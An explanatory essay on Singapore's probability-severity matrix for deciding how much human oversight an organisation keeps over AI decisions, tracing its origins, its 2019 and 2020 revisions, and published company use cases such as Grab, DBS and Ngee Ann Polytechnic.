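# Singapore's Probability-Severity Matrix for Choosing Human Involvement in AI Decisions

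## What is the matrix, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Singapore's probability-severity matrix is a two-by-two grid for deciding how closely people should oversee the decisions an organisation makes with artificial intelligence (AI). One axis is the probability that a decision harms someone, and the other is the severity of that harm. An organisation places its AI system on the grid and then decides how much control a person keeps over it. The grid is part of the Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework), voluntary guidance that Singapore's government released in January 2019 and revised in January 2020.

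Suppose a bank buys software that can approve or refuse loans without help from staff. Before using it, the bank has to decide whether an employee will approve each decision, watch and step in when something goes wrong, or stay out altogether. If an employee approves everything, the bank loses much of the speed it bought the software for. If nobody can intervene, the software may refuse a creditworthy applicant without anyone at the bank being able to stop it. By the late 2010s, governments and international bodies had begun to issue ethical principles for AI, but a bank can't work out which option to choose from a principle such as "AI should be human-centric". The matrix was an attempt to help organizations apply such principles when making that choice.

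### The Model Framework

The guidance comes from the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's data protection regulator, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which the country's Personal Data Protection Act designates as the PDPC. The current text is the second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). PDPC wrote it for companies and other entities that deploy AI at scale, in any sector and with any kind of algorithm, though mainly with machine learning in mind. It is not intended for firms that are only updating an off-the-shelf package that now includes AI.

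Adoption is voluntary and doesn't excuse anyone from existing law. A bank or hospital, for example, still has to follow the rules of its sector. Adopting may help an organization gain the confidence of customers and other stakeholders, and may give it a record showing that it made reasonable efforts to handle data and algorithms responsibly.

The guidance has four parts, which cover internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with the people affected. The matrix is in the second part, which PDPC describes as a method for setting an organisation's "risk appetite", meaning the amount of risk it will accept to get what it wants. A company first writes down its commercial objective, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and then weighs that objective against the risks of using AI, guided by its corporate values.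 PDPC advises companies to consider an alternative without AI where the cost of deploying AI ethically exceeds the benefit. But it wrote the guidance for organisations that have already decided to deploy AI, so by the time they reach the matrix, the remaining question is how much oversight to add.

### The three levels of human involvement

PDPC offers three answers to that question, and it defines each by what a person can do to a decision.

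With a *human-in-the-loop*, the AI only makes recommendations. The person keeps full control, and no decision takes effect until they actively approve it, for example by giving a command to proceed. PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition and then makes the final decision. PDPC says the system has to give the doctor enough information to make an informed decision, such as which factors it used and how much weight each carried.

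In a *human-out-of-the-loop* system, the AI has full control and no human can override it. This is stricter than the everyday sense of "automated". If staff can stop an individual decision but seldom do, the system is still formally human-over-the-loop. The definition concerns only the execution of decisions, so a company can put a system in this class and still review its results every month, retrain it or withdraw it. PDPC's first example is a shop's recommendation system, which suggests products to customers based on their demographic and behavioural profiles and may build new profiles as it runs. The second is an airline that uses a machine learning model to forecast demand or likely disruptions and feeds the forecasts to another program, which optimises the flight schedule. The airline example shows that PDPC did not limit full automation to minor decisions, since a poor schedule can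 harm passengers much more than a poor product recommendation harms shoppers.

The middle level is *human-over-the-loop*, also called human-on-the-loop. The AI acts while a person supervises it, and that person can adjust its parameters as it runs or take over when the model fails or encounters an unexpected event. PDPC gives the example of satellite navigation. The system plans several routes and the driver picks one, then can change the parameters during the trip, for example to avoid congestion, without having to reprogram the route.

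The navigation system is a loose example because it only offers routes and a person chooses among them, which by PDPC's own definitions puts a human *in* the loop. PDPC nearly conceded this in the first edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), where a passage on what to tell customers notes that the user of the same navigation system decides which route to take. A better example would be a fraud filter that blocks suspicious card payments on its own while an analyst monitors it, lifts mistaken blocks and loosens the threshold when it blocks too many honest customers.

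The example also raises the question of whose involvement counts. A driver who picks a suggested route and a shopper who picks a suggested product are doing much the same thing, yet PDPC classifies the first as "over the loop" and the second as "out of the loop". The shopping classification makes sense if the relevant decision is the shop's decision to display the product, which involves no employee, and the purchase is a separate decision by the shopper. That seems the right reading, and it suggests that anyone applying the definitions needs to establish which decision is at issue, and whose it is, before classifying the person's involvement.

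### The discussion paper of June 2018

The navigation example makes more sense in PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data*, published on 5 June 2018. PDPC adapted the first edition from this paper, as the minister for communications and information acknowledged in the foreword. In the discussion paper, "human-over-the-loop" meant that a person has already made a choice and relies on the system for options on how to carry it out. The example fits that definition because the driver sets the destination and the system proposes routes. PDPC then changed the definition, first to a person who can adjust parameters during operation and later to a supervisor who can take control, but kept the navigation example.

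Both halves of the later tool were already in the paper. It gave the three levels the same names, though two of the examples were different. PDPC illustrated human-in-the-loop with an employee whose computer suggests options for the case at hand. It illustrated human-out-of-the-loop with a cleaning robot that plans its own path around a site, avoiding "no-go zones" that people set in advance, and added that such systems need a way to identify and handle exceptions.

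The grid also appeared there, as a "decision matrix" based on the probability and severity of harm to consumers. In PDPC's one example, an organisation that judges both to be high may decide that a human-in-the-loop is appropriate. PDPC added in a footnote that keeping a person in the loop is not an admission that the system is dangerous. Another footnote defines harm as physical, psychological, emotional and economic.

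PDPC drew two further conclusions about the high-risk case. First, the organisation should set up governance processes that focus on repeatability (the system decides the same way in the same circumstances) and traceability (someone can reconstruct how it reached a result). Second, because a person makes the final decision, the organisation may decide it need not give customers much information about its internal processes. The second conclusion is odd because an employee's sign-off would allow a company to disclose less in the cases where the potential harm is greatest. If the employee mostly accepts what the system proposes, customers get less information with little added protection.

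The paper reflected PDPC's preference for technology-neutral, "light-touch" governance. PDPC wanted to avoid distorting the development of AI by making rules too early, and it hoped that the private sector would write voluntary codes. Those it thanked for feedback included government ministries and agencies, Amazon Web Services, Facebook and Microsoft. In a fact sheet of the same date, IMDA (2018) presented the paper as one of three linked initiatives. Another was an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, which was to use the paper in its work. ACN Newswire (2018) reported that the council discussed the paper at its first meeting, on 30 November 2018, and that its members came from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba as well as from local companies and consumer interests. Less than two months later, PDPC released the first edition, still labelled a proposal for consultation, at the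 World Economic Forum in Davos.

In 2018 the choice of oversight was the last of four stages, after objectives, governance measures and customer relations. The Model Framework moved it to second, ahead of the guidance on data and models.

### From weapons to credit scores

PDPC noted in the discussion paper that it had adapted the three "loop" approaches from *The Scored Society*, a 2014 American law review article by Danielle Keats Citron and Frank Pasquale, then both law professors at the University of Maryland. They were writing about automated scores that rate people as borrowers, tenants or employees. They objected that such scores were secret and often arbitrary, and they wanted expert oversight. To show what oversight might mean, they drew on the more developed debate about "killer robots".

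Their source was *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch produced with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC). It sorts robotic weapons by the amount of human involvement in their actions. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, while an operator oversees it and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch wrote that people "often" divided weapons this way, so the terms are older than the report. Governments made similar distinctions in different words. In a review of US policy, Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013) matched the on-the-loop weapon to what a Pentagon directive called a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

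The meaning of the middle term changed as the vocabulary spread, then moved back towards the original. Human Rights Watch used "human on the loop" for a supervisor who could override the system. PDPC's 2018 example was a driver who sets a goal and receives suggestions, a role with no counterpart in the weapons scheme. The supervisor in the second edition, who can take over, is much closer to the original.

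The purpose of the categories changed more deeply. Human Rights Watch used them to call for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, among which it counted any weapon whose operator supervises so little that the machine is effectively out of the loop. (It cited a US Army lawyer, a proponent of such robots, who accepted that oversight is worthless if the operator is a rubber stamp.) Citron and Pasquale granted that the stakes of war far exceed those of a higher interest rate, but they used the comparison to argue that a human reviewer must be able to respond to serious concerns about a score. A blog post on their article by Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) restated the three categories for civilian systems and warned that gradually pushing people off the loop could lead to government by algorithm. PDPC adopted the categories without these warnings. Its guidance treats an out-of-the-loop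 system as an ordinary option, and as the right one where little harm can result. That is surely sensible for a shop's recommendations, but the three definitions omit the earlier writers' test of whether the supervisor has any real effect, apart from requiring that a human in the loop receive enough information.

### The grid from safety engineering

The other half of the tool is a risk matrix, a grid that sorts risks into cells by rough categories of likelihood and consequence. PDPC named no source for its version. Such matrices were by then common in engineering, and one early use of the idea was in American military procurement. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), which replaced a 1969 standard, defines risk as "an expression of possible loss in terms of hazard severity and hazard probability", which are the two axes of the matrix. The department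 allowed engineers to express probability in numbers or in words, and it defined severity by the worst potential consequence of a hazard. By the time of the department's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), the standard included a table of severity categories, a table of probability levels and two examples of a "hazard risk assessment matrix" that combines them.

The long use of these grids does not prove that they work. In *Retrospective on the risk matrix, part 1*, Moseman (2024) searched the historical literature of mathematics, risk and engineering and found no testing of the risk matrix and no mathematical foundation for it. He classed it with the Likert scale, the ordered set of answers used in opinion surveys, which he says spread into engineering.

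Singapore's matrix goes directly from the size of a risk to the amount of human supervision. Safety engineers use related matrices to judge how serious a hazard is, and then look for a remedy. The 1993 standard lists the remedies in order of precedence: design the hazard down to a minimum, add safety devices, add warning devices, and only then rely on procedures and training, which depend on people behaving correctly. PDPC's Model Framework does cover design remedies such as testing, robustness and regular tuning in its part on data and models, but the matrix doesn't include them, so a company that consults only the matrix will find human involvement as the only kind of safeguard.

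## How does the matrix work, and what changed between 2019 and 2020?

The matrix comes near the end of a longer procedure. In the second edition, PDPC asks an organisation to settle what it wants from AI, identify the risks and decide what counts as harm before it uses the matrix. The organisation largely fixes its place in the matrix during these early steps, when it decides which harm to consider and how serious that harm is.

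### From the objective to the written record

A company first decides on its commercial objective. PDPC's examples include new product features that give consumers more choice. The company then weighs this objective against the risks, guided by corporate values that may reflect what people expect in the places where it operates. For example, an advertisement for gaming may be acceptable in one country but not in another. Risks also differ between uses within a country. Recommending products in an online mall or automatically approving travel insurance may put individuals at less risk than offering algorithmic trading to sophisticated investors.

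If the planned use conflicts with the company's own values, PDPC asks the company to make any departure from them knowingly and to write down why, but doesn't tell it to abandon the plan.

Some risks appear only when a system affects many people at once. If enough investors follow the same stock recommendation algorithm, they may buy and sell together and make the market more volatile, even if each recommendation was reasonable for the person who received it. PDPC also reminds companies of risks to themselves, such as damage to their reputation.

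The company then defines harm and estimates its probability and severity. PDPC leaves all of this to the company because the answers vary by sector. At a hospital, the harm might be a wrong diagnosis, while at a clothing store it might be a recommendation for the wrong shirt. Guidance for every sector probably can't avoid this. But PDPC also draws no line between high and low on either axis. Unlike engineers using the American military standard of 1993, a company has to invent its own categories.

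PDPC also doesn't specify whether a company should estimate the probability of harm per decision or over a period such as a year. It describes harm that results from "the decision", which suggests per decision. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year, each with a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm. The company should expect about ten harmful decisions a year, and if errors are independent, a year without any is extremely unlikely. Two careful companies could therefore place the same system on opposite sides of the grid if one used the probability per decision and the other used the probability per year.

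The most practical help with judging harm is in the Model Framework's part on internal governance, separate from the matrix. There, PDPC suggests that companies assign particular staff to assess the risks and choose the level of human involvement. It gives those staff several questions to work through, including who is most vulnerable, how the system affects them, how to assess the scale of the impact and how to get feedback from the people affected.

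PDPC describes the process as iterative, so the company's work continues after it chooses a level of human involvement. It keeps looking for risks, reduces those it finds and maintains a response plan in case its efforts fail. It documents this work in a risk impact assessment, which it reviews periodically. PDPC expects the assessment to give the company more confidence in its system and help it answer challenges from individuals, other businesses and regulators. Because PDPC sets so few thresholds, this record is probably the most useful product of the exercise for an outsider. A regulator has no official scale for checking a "low severity" rating, but can ask for the company's reasons.

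### The grid and its unassigned cells

PDPC puts severity on the matrix's vertical axis and probability on its horizontal axis, and labels the cells as follows.

| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| High severity of harm | High severity, low probability | High severity, high probability |
| Low severity of harm | Low severity, low probability | Low severity, high probability |

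Each cell's label only repeats its position in the grid. PDPC doesn't assign human-in-the-loop, human-over-the-loop or human-out-of-the-loop to any cell. It calls the grid a "design framework" to help organisations determine how much human involvement they need. A reader can reasonably infer that more harm calls for more involvement, but with four cells and three levels of involvement, that inference doesn't fully determine which level belongs to each cell.

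PDPC's one suggestion from 2018 was to use a human-in-the-loop where probability and severity are both high. Neither edition of the Model Framework includes this suggestion next to the grid, so a company that has only the Framework gets less help with that cell than a reader of the 2018 paper did.

The axes also cover fewer kinds of harm than the steps before them. PDPC defines harm here as harm to an individual or organisation that results from a decision about that same individual or organisation. Read literally, this excludes injury to a pedestrian whom a delivery robot knocks over while deciding how to reach a customer. It also excludes investors' losses caused by other people following the same algorithm, a risk PDPC raises a few paragraphs earlier. A company can still weigh such harms when it considers its objective, but it has no instruction to include them when it places the system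 on the grid.

PDPC came closer to assigning the levels in *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, a short sheet for companies that followed the second edition. The sheet sets the three levels against a single scale of "severity and probability of harm", from low to high, and reuses the Model Framework's examples, from recommendation engines to medical diagnosis. It shows that people should be more involved as harm increases. But because the scale combines the matrix's two axes, it settles only the cells that were already easy, where severity and probability are both low or both high. A harm that is severe but improbable, or frequent but trivial, has no obvious place on the scale.

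### The online food retailer

PDPC applies the grid to one example, an online shop that wants to use AI to recommend food products to customers based on their browsing and purchase history, without staff involvement. The shop's commercial objective is operational efficiency.

PDPC defines the harm as the effect of recommendations that don't address customers' perceived needs. It judges the severity low because customers decide for themselves whether to buy, and says the probability "may be high or low", depending on how well the system works. Because severity is low, it concludes that the assessment points to human-out-of-the-loop. The retailer then regularly reviews this choice, reassessing severity and probability and considering changes in society's norms and values.

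In PDPC's example, severity alone decides the level of human involvement. PDPC never settles the probability of harm, so its conclusion has to hold whether that probability is high or low, even if every recommendation were wrong. PDPC prints the label "Human-out-of-the-loop" on the example's copy of the grid, and its reasoning supports that label for both low-severity cells. Probability could therefore matter only where severity is high, and PDPC gives no worked example there.

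The conclusion also goes further than the premise supports. If the harm is minor, nobody *needs* to intervene, but under PDPC's definition of human-out-of-the-loop, nobody *can* override the system's decisions. Suppose the manufacturer of a frozen meal discovers that a batch is contaminated. The retailer would want to stop recommending that meal at once, and keeping a switch to do so would cost very little. Strictly speaking, the switch would make the system human-over-the-loop. PDPC probably didn't mean to discourage this, and the sheet's looser wording, that human-out-of-the-loop "could be considered for adoption", is more compatible with keeping a switch.

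The judgement that severity is low depends on the customer's freedom to refuse. That argument is good when the harm is an irrelevant suggestion, which wastes a few seconds, but much weaker when the harm comes about through the customer's own choices. PDPC gave an example in the first edition, where it noted that the system might consistently promote sugary drinks to certain people and that, with growing concern about diabetes, the retailer should consider adjusting its models to promote them less. These customers are just as free to refuse, but here the harm is a suggestion they want too much rather than one they don't want.

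PDPC removed the remark in 2020 and gave no reason. The removal matters because the remark showed how a harm that a company had rated as trivial could become serious without any change to the software. PDPC had also suggested changing the model, which would work better and cost less than having an employee approve each soft drink recommendation. The example still includes a review, but it no longer illustrates what a review might find.

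PDPC acknowledges in a note beneath the example that it is a simple illustration using "bright-line norms and values", and invites organisations to test the method on cases with more complex ethical dilemmas.

### Severe but improbable harm

The cell for high severity and low probability is the hardest. For example, an electricity supplier might use software that detects meter tampering and disconnects the customers it suspects. Even if the software is nearly always right, a household that loses power by mistake may suffer badly, particularly if someone there depends on medical equipment.

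The supplier could have an employee approve each disconnection, let the software act while a supervisor watches for mistakes, or conclude that errors are too rare to justify either. The matrix gives no basis for choosing among these options. Requiring approval (human-in-the-loop) seems clearly right here, because there are few disconnections and a day's delay does little damage. A trading system that very occasionally makes a ruinous trade belongs in the same cell, but it trades too fast for anyone to approve each trade.

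The two cases suggest that PDPC had a good reason to leave the cell blank, because any level it assigned would be wrong for some systems in it. But this also limits the matrix, because if two systems in one cell need different levels of involvement, something other than the cell has to determine the level.

In the second edition, PDPC warns readers not to infer that probability and severity are the only factors, though it considers them generally among the more important ones. The fourth footnote lists others that companies may find relevant: whether the harm is physical or intangible; whether it is reversible and, as a corollary, whether the individual can obtain recourse; and whether it is "operationally feasible or meaningful" for a human to be involved.

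PDPC doesn't explain how reversibility should affect the choice, but the definitions of the levels suggest an answer. A human-in-the-loop can prevent harm by acting before a decision takes effect. A supervisor over the loop often acts after the system has made a mistake, which is good enough only if someone can still correct it. The case for requiring approval in advance is therefore stronger when the harm is more permanent. The electricity supplier can restore power to most households within hours, but it can't undo the harm to a patient whose ventilator stopped, so it has reason to check for such patients before disconnecting anyone.

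Reversibility and recourse are also less closely related than the footnote implies. Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) explains reversibility as whether recourse is easily available to the affected party. But a patient's family may win compensation, a form of recourse, even though the harm has not been reversed. A customer may also have no way to reach the clerk who could correct an error on their record in a minute. A company that uses the footnote would do better to consider the two separately.

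PDPC had already raised reversibility in the first edition's part on customer relations, where it suggested telling people whether a decision is reversible. Its example was a credit rating that may lead one lender and others like it to refuse a loan, though the applicant can reverse the decision by providing more evidence of creditworthiness. The second edition, in 2020, made reversibility a reason to design the system differently, whereas the first had treated it as something to tell customers after the company had designed its system.

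The feasibility factor works in the opposite direction from the other two, since it can justify less human involvement. PDPC's examples are high-speed financial trading, where a human-in-the-loop would be unfeasible, and driverless vehicles, where it would be impractical. Both can do severe harm. If a company reduces human involvement because the system is too fast to supervise, the danger remains, so the company needs some other protection, such as limits on what the system may do, but the footnote doesn't mention any. The word "meaningful" is more helpful because it lets a company ask whether the person would have any real influence, as Human Rights Watch had asked about weapons.

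### The rule for safety-critical systems

For safety-critical systems, PDPC separately says it would be prudent for organisations to ensure that a person can take control and that the system gives that person enough information to make meaningful decisions. Where human control isn't possible, the fallback is to shut the system down safely.

The recommendation applies independently of the grid, however improbable an accident is, so it answers part of the question that PDPC left open about severe but improbable harm. A company that operates an automated crane, for example, shouldn't use the crane's excellent record to justify removing the emergency stop. In terms of the three levels, a safety-critical system should normally be at least human-over-the-loop, and a system that nobody can steer should still have a safe way to stop.

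PDPC's passage on safety-critical systems doesn't require anyone to approve decisions in advance, even where a mistake could kill someone. It also doesn't define "safety-critical". The term plainly covers driverless vehicles and industrial machinery. Whether it covers the electricity supplier's software is debatable, because the software only manages accounts but a disconnection can endanger a life. The term presumably doesn't cover other severe harms, such as a wrong decision that leaves someone without a home or a job. For these, a company still has only the grid and the footnote to guide it.

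Stopping safely can also be difficult. A driverless car that switches off on a motorway may cause the accident the shutdown was meant to prevent. PDPC's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework*, the self-assessment guide (ISAGO) that accompanied the second edition, is somewhat more specific and suggests controls for a "graceful shutdown" or a return to a safe state.

### What PDPC changed in 2020

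The matrix has the same cells, axes and labels in the 2019 and 2020 editions. PDPC changed the text around it, and most of those changes make the matrix less decisive.

In 2019, PDPC presented a matrix "to classify the probability and severity of harm". Organisations were to use it to consider a decision's impact and "on that basis" identify the level of human involvement they required. This wording implied that the cell determined the level, although PDPC hadn't said how. The 2020 text drops "on that basis" and adds the warning about other factors and the footnote. This describes the matrix better, because a grid with no assigned levels can't be the whole basis for a choice.

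PDPC also renamed this part of the guidance. The 2019 title was "Determining AI Decision-Making Model", while the 2020 title refers to how far people are involved when AI supports decision-making. In its summary of the updates, PDPC said only that it wanted the title to reflect the content accurately. The old title was confusing because "Model" could mean the software, the Model Framework or the section's actual subject, the division of labour between the software and its human users.

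The first edition's axes covered harm to individuals, and the second edition added harm to organisations. This means an organisation about which someone else makes a decision, such as a small firm that applies to a bank for credit, rather than the company that deploys the AI. In the second edition, PDPC also added that companies can use the guidance when they sell to other businesses as well as to consumers, which probably explains the change.

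In 2019 PDPC told organisations to ensure that a person could take control of a safety-critical system, but its definition of human-over-the-loop, the middle level of involvement, didn't guarantee this. The 2020 definition gives the supervisor the ability to take over, which matches the safety rule and makes the middle level a credible option for systems whose failures are rare but serious. Out-Law's *Singapore updates AI use guidance in digital Davos push*, a legal news report from the week of the release, mentioned the clarified supervisory role and the added factors among the main changes.

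PDPC softened its language throughout this part. The table compares the wording in the two editions.

| Step | First edition (2019) | Second edition (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the commercial objective | "should decide" | "can start by deciding" |
| Weigh it against the risks | "should then weigh" | "can then be weighed" |
| Consider differences between countries | "should consider" | "it is also desirable" |
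| Let corporate values guide the weighing | "should be guided" | "should ideally be guided" |
| Keep identifying and reviewing risks | "should continually identify" | "it is desirable" |
| Let a person take control of safety-critical systems | "should ensure" | "it would be prudent" |

The guidance was always voluntary, so PDPC gave up no legal power by softening the wording. It softened other parts in the same way. In the 2019 edition, companies "should include some or all" of a list of governance features, while in the 2020 edition they "may wish to consider" them. The difference hardly matters for most of the steps in the table, but it does for the last row. A company that ran dangerous machinery without any means of human control would have contradicted the first edition, but in 2020 it would only have been imprudent. This seems a poor place to relax the wording, since the rule is the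 only firm minimum that PDPC attaches to the matrix.

The revision was not fully consistent, because PDPC still says in large type beside the text that organisations "should" decide on their objectives before deploying AI and then weigh them against the risks.

PDPC also changed a comparison in the introduction that illustrates how some automated decisions matter more than others. In 2019, it wrote that a decision in medical diagnosis will have a greater impact on an individual than one in processing a bank loan. In 2020, it replaced the bank loan with a product recommendation and wrote that the impact is "arguably" greater. The new comparison is easier to accept but less useful, because most companies already know that a diagnosis matters more than a product recommendation. Many would like to know how to treat a loan, and PDPC now offers no comparison for it.

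### What the consultation can explain

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework for public consultation* (2019) reported that the authorities had released the first edition for consultation, pilot adoption and feedback. Two responses from June 2019 help explain what readers found lacking, though PDPC's summary of the updates doesn't attribute any change to a particular respondent. In the foreword to the second edition, the minister credited the experience of organisations that had adopted AI, and feedback from Singapore's participation in European Commission and OECD expert groups.

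LawTech.Asia (2019), an organisation that writes about law and technology, responded to the framework and wrote a version for legal technology companies. Its main criticism was that PDPC could explain its guidelines further and state its aims more specifically. PDPC added much more explanation in 2020, including examples from named companies in each part. However, much of the new material on human involvement gives companies more discretion, so it would only partly satisfy someone who wanted more specific instructions.

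The other response, the Non-Profit Working Group on AI's *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019), bears more directly on the matrix. The group included AI researchers, data scientists and members of the local branches of DataKind and Effective Altruism. It pointed out that search engines, chatbots and image generators don't fit neatly under decision-making, although people still need to assess their risks. It proposed the title "Assessing Risk and Calibrating Human Oversight" and asked PDPC to refer to a degree of oversight instead of a decision-making model.

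PDPC made a very similar substitution when it adopted "level of human involvement", so the Non-Profit Working Group on AI may well have influenced it. But PDPC didn't accept the main reason for the group's proposal, and it kept "decision-making" in the title and in the description of the matrix. It did broaden its definition of AI to include systems that produce "an output or decision", such as a prediction, recommendation or classification, but it left out content generation, which the group's suggested definition had named. The group was concerned that a system could do harm without refusing anyone a service, for instance by understanding only American or British accents. With such a system, it's difficult to identify the decision about an individual that PDPC's axes require.

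In its response, the group didn't comment on the matrix paragraphs or the retailer example, so the reasons for adding the footnote and removing the sugary drinks remain unknown. Its suggestion about risk would have improved the procedure. The group argued that companies should consider the likelihood and severity of harm from false positives and false negatives separately, and could compare both with the errors people make when taking the same decisions.

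PDPC didn't add this comparison to the steps around the matrix, though it would have been valuable. The electricity supplier's software can disconnect an honest customer or overlook a dishonest one. These errors harm different people to different degrees, and a single position on the grid doesn't show the difference. The supplier also needs to know how often its employees wrongly disconnect people. If they do so more often than the software, having them make the final decision could increase the harm the supplier wants to prevent.

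## How have companies used it to choose a level of oversight?

The main evidence is a set of examples that companies supplied and Singapore's authorities published. Examples from Grab and Suade Labs follow the food retailer in PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework Second Edition* (2020). PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, released at the same time, covers eight more organisations, and its sequel, *Volume 2*, adds another eight. The accounts are self-reported and their publisher also sponsors the framework, so they can't prove that any company chose well. They do show what companies considered a good reason for choosing one level of oversight over another, which was often something other than probability or severity.

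### Grab's 5,000 trips a minute

Grab, a Singapore-based company that offers ride-hailing, food delivery and electronic payments, uses AI to decide which driver gets which trip. The model uses data on the types of trip a driver prefers, where the driver likes to start and end the day, and other driving habits. Grab aims to make better matches and reduce cancellations.

PDPC reports that Grab considered scale and the severity and probability of harm to users if the model worked badly. Grab makes over 5,000 allocations a minute, and having a person review each one would make the service slower and more expensive for customers. Grab concluded that people couldn't handle so many allocations, and that a poor allocation often does little or no harm to life. It chose human-out-of-the-loop and continues to review the model's performance.

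As a rough illustration of the first reason, suppose a reviewer needs ten seconds per trip. Reviewing 5,000 trips a minute would then take 50,000 seconds of work, so Grab would need about 833 reviewers working at any moment. Covering three eight-hour shifts would take about 2,500 people a day, before allowing for breaks.

However, this rules out only human-in-the-loop. A few supervisors could provide human-over-the-loop oversight at any volume by watching cancellations and waiting times across the city and adjusting the model when something looked wrong. Grab therefore needs its second reason, low harm, to justify human-out-of-the-loop.

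That reason depends on measuring harm as "harm to life", which leaves out economic harm. If the model regularly gives a driver short, badly paid trips, the driver loses income even though nobody is in danger. Each allocation costs the driver very little, but the losses add up over thousands of trips. Grab may still have chosen the right level, since an employee who approved trips one at a time would probably not notice this pattern. Checking how the model distributes earnings would protect drivers better.

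### Suade Labs and two levels for one product

Suade Labs sells software that helps financial institutions produce the data and reports their regulators require, and analyse how regulations affect them. Suade considered how much legal or policy knowledge a person needs to interpret the software's results, and how much it would cost a client to break the rules because of a wrong suggestion. Both were high, so it chose human-in-the-loop.

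The cost of breaking the rules falls under severity, but Suade's first factor, the need for expertise, concerns what a human reviewer can add. A reviewer who doesn't understand banking regulation could approve every suggestion without making the client any safer. This factor therefore helps explain what "meaningful" means in PDPC's footnote on other factors.

Suade chose a different level for tuning the same model. By default, the software favours false positives over false negatives, so it presumably flags some rules that don't apply in order to miss fewer that do. When Suade asked its users, some preferred the reverse, so it made the tuning human-over-the-loop to let people adjust the balance for different users.

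The two levels are consistent because one applies to whether to act on a suggestion and the other to how cautious the software should be in making suggestions. A company that places the whole product on the matrix would overlook the second decision, which affects every suggestion the experts see. Suade also treats the two kinds of error separately, as the Non-Profit Working Group on AI recommended in 2019.

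### DBS and the money-laundering filter

DBS, the largest bank in Southeast Asia by assets, is the only company in these examples that mentions the matrix by name. Its existing surveillance system, which didn't use AI, raised alerts about suspicious transactions, and staff spent much of their time reviewing false ones. DBS built a model to filter the alerts. According to PDPC, the bank considered "among other things, the probability-severity of harm matrix" and chose human-over-the-loop.

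If the filter's model gives high confidence that an alert is false, nobody reviews it. If the confidence is low, an employee reviews the alert, and if the alert has a high risk rating, staff investigate it in detail. DBS thus chooses the level of oversight for each alert rather than for the whole system, and its employees spend their time on the doubtful ones. This suggests a way to handle systems whose errors are severe but improbable, for which the matrix gives no guidance.

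The label "human-over-the-loop" describes this arrangement only loosely. A person decides what to do about each alert except those the model dismisses, which no one sees, so the filter is a mixture of human-in-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. The threshold determines how many alerts get each treatment. If DBS lowered it until the model dismissed nearly all of them, the bank could keep the same label with hardly any oversight. PDPC doesn't publish the threshold, and DBS has a good reason to keep details of the filter private, since criminals could use them to avoid detection.

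Before relying on the filter, DBS ran it alongside the existing system for four months on about 4,600 alerts from about 2,500 customers. As a hypothetical example, if the filter had dismissed half of these alerts with an average confidence of 99%, and that confidence was accurate, it would have dismissed about 23 genuine alerts. Whether the bank could accept that depends on what those customers were doing, which the model's confidence doesn't measure.

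DBS was surely right to consider harm to third parties too, although PDPC's axes, read literally, leave it out. PDPC writes that the bank weighed efficiency against "the impact of false positives being missed out", which presumably means the impact of wrongly dismissing suspicious transactions. When the filter wrongly dismisses an alert about a money launderer, the launderer benefits, and the harm falls on the victims of the underlying crime and on the bank if its regulator penalises it.

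### Leaving the final decision with a person

Five other organisations chose human-in-the-loop and kept it, for quite different reasons.

HSBC adopted this level for all its AI systems, citing its large customer base and strong regulatory scrutiny. For loans, a neural network scores each application and sorts applicants into risk tiers. Staff consider the score alongside the applicant's credit history and debt-to-income ratio, then approve or decline the loan. Because every system gets the same level of oversight, HSBC does not need the matrix to choose one.

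The pharmaceutical company MSD used AI to predict which employees at one of its offices were likely to leave. It worried that acting on a wrong prediction could lead to unfair treatment, such as in benefits. The model therefore only identifies the employees most likely to leave, and a few selected leaders can see the list. MSD chose this level of oversight based on the severity of the possible harm. Human approval protects employees from an automatic penalty, but a manager could still pass someone over for promotion because the model predicts, perhaps correctly, that they will leave.

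At RenalTeam, which runs dialysis centres, a model predicts which patients will need to go to hospital. Mistakes in either direction can affect patients' lives, so nurses make the final decision. To compare the model with the nurses, the project team had the nurses record their own predictions for a month. Engineers then ran the model on the same patients and checked both sets of predictions against what had happened. PDPC reports that the model was 36% better in precision, meaning that a smaller share of its alarms were false. It doesn't report how many hospitalisations each missed, which is probably the more dangerous error. Still, companies need this kind of comparison between people and software to estimate probability, and few of the other examples include one.

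Omada Health, an American company that coaches people with obesity-related diseases, considered factors similar to the matrix's in its risk assessment, which covered the programme's impact and the probability of negative health outcomes. Its software suggests messages, and a health coach reviews each one before sending it. But the company's stated reason for this level of oversight was that the coach knows the participant and can empathise.

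The City of Darwin, in Australia, chose the same level for a much less consequential system. Its software counts pedestrians and vehicles in street camera footage and produces anonymised reports for city planning. City staff review the reports, and the system makes no decisions by itself. One wrong count would probably do little harm, so the matrix would allow much less human involvement. The city may have been cautious because residents had concerns about the cameras.

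### Automating only the favourable answer

Ngee Ann Polytechnic, a college in Singapore, automated part of its admissions without letting software reject anyone. Its staff used to spend 470 hours reading over 4,000 early applications to three of its schools. In 2019 it introduced a model that selects applicants for interview based on their written statements. Lecturers then read the applications the model didn't select and can invite those applicants too. The polytechnic calls this human-over-the-loop, but by PDPC's definitions rejections have a human in the loop, because they take effect only after a lecturer has read the application.

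This protection also took a lot of staff time. The model finished its review in two hours, but the schools saved only 135 hours in total, which suggests that people still spent well over 300. The lecturers' reading was still needed because the model was only 76% accurate.

The insurer Sompo uses a similar arrangement for personal accident claims. Its model sorts claims by fraud risk. Sompo pays the low-risk claims immediately, and its investigators examine the high-risk ones and decide what to do. Between 10% and 20% of customers received their money within minutes.

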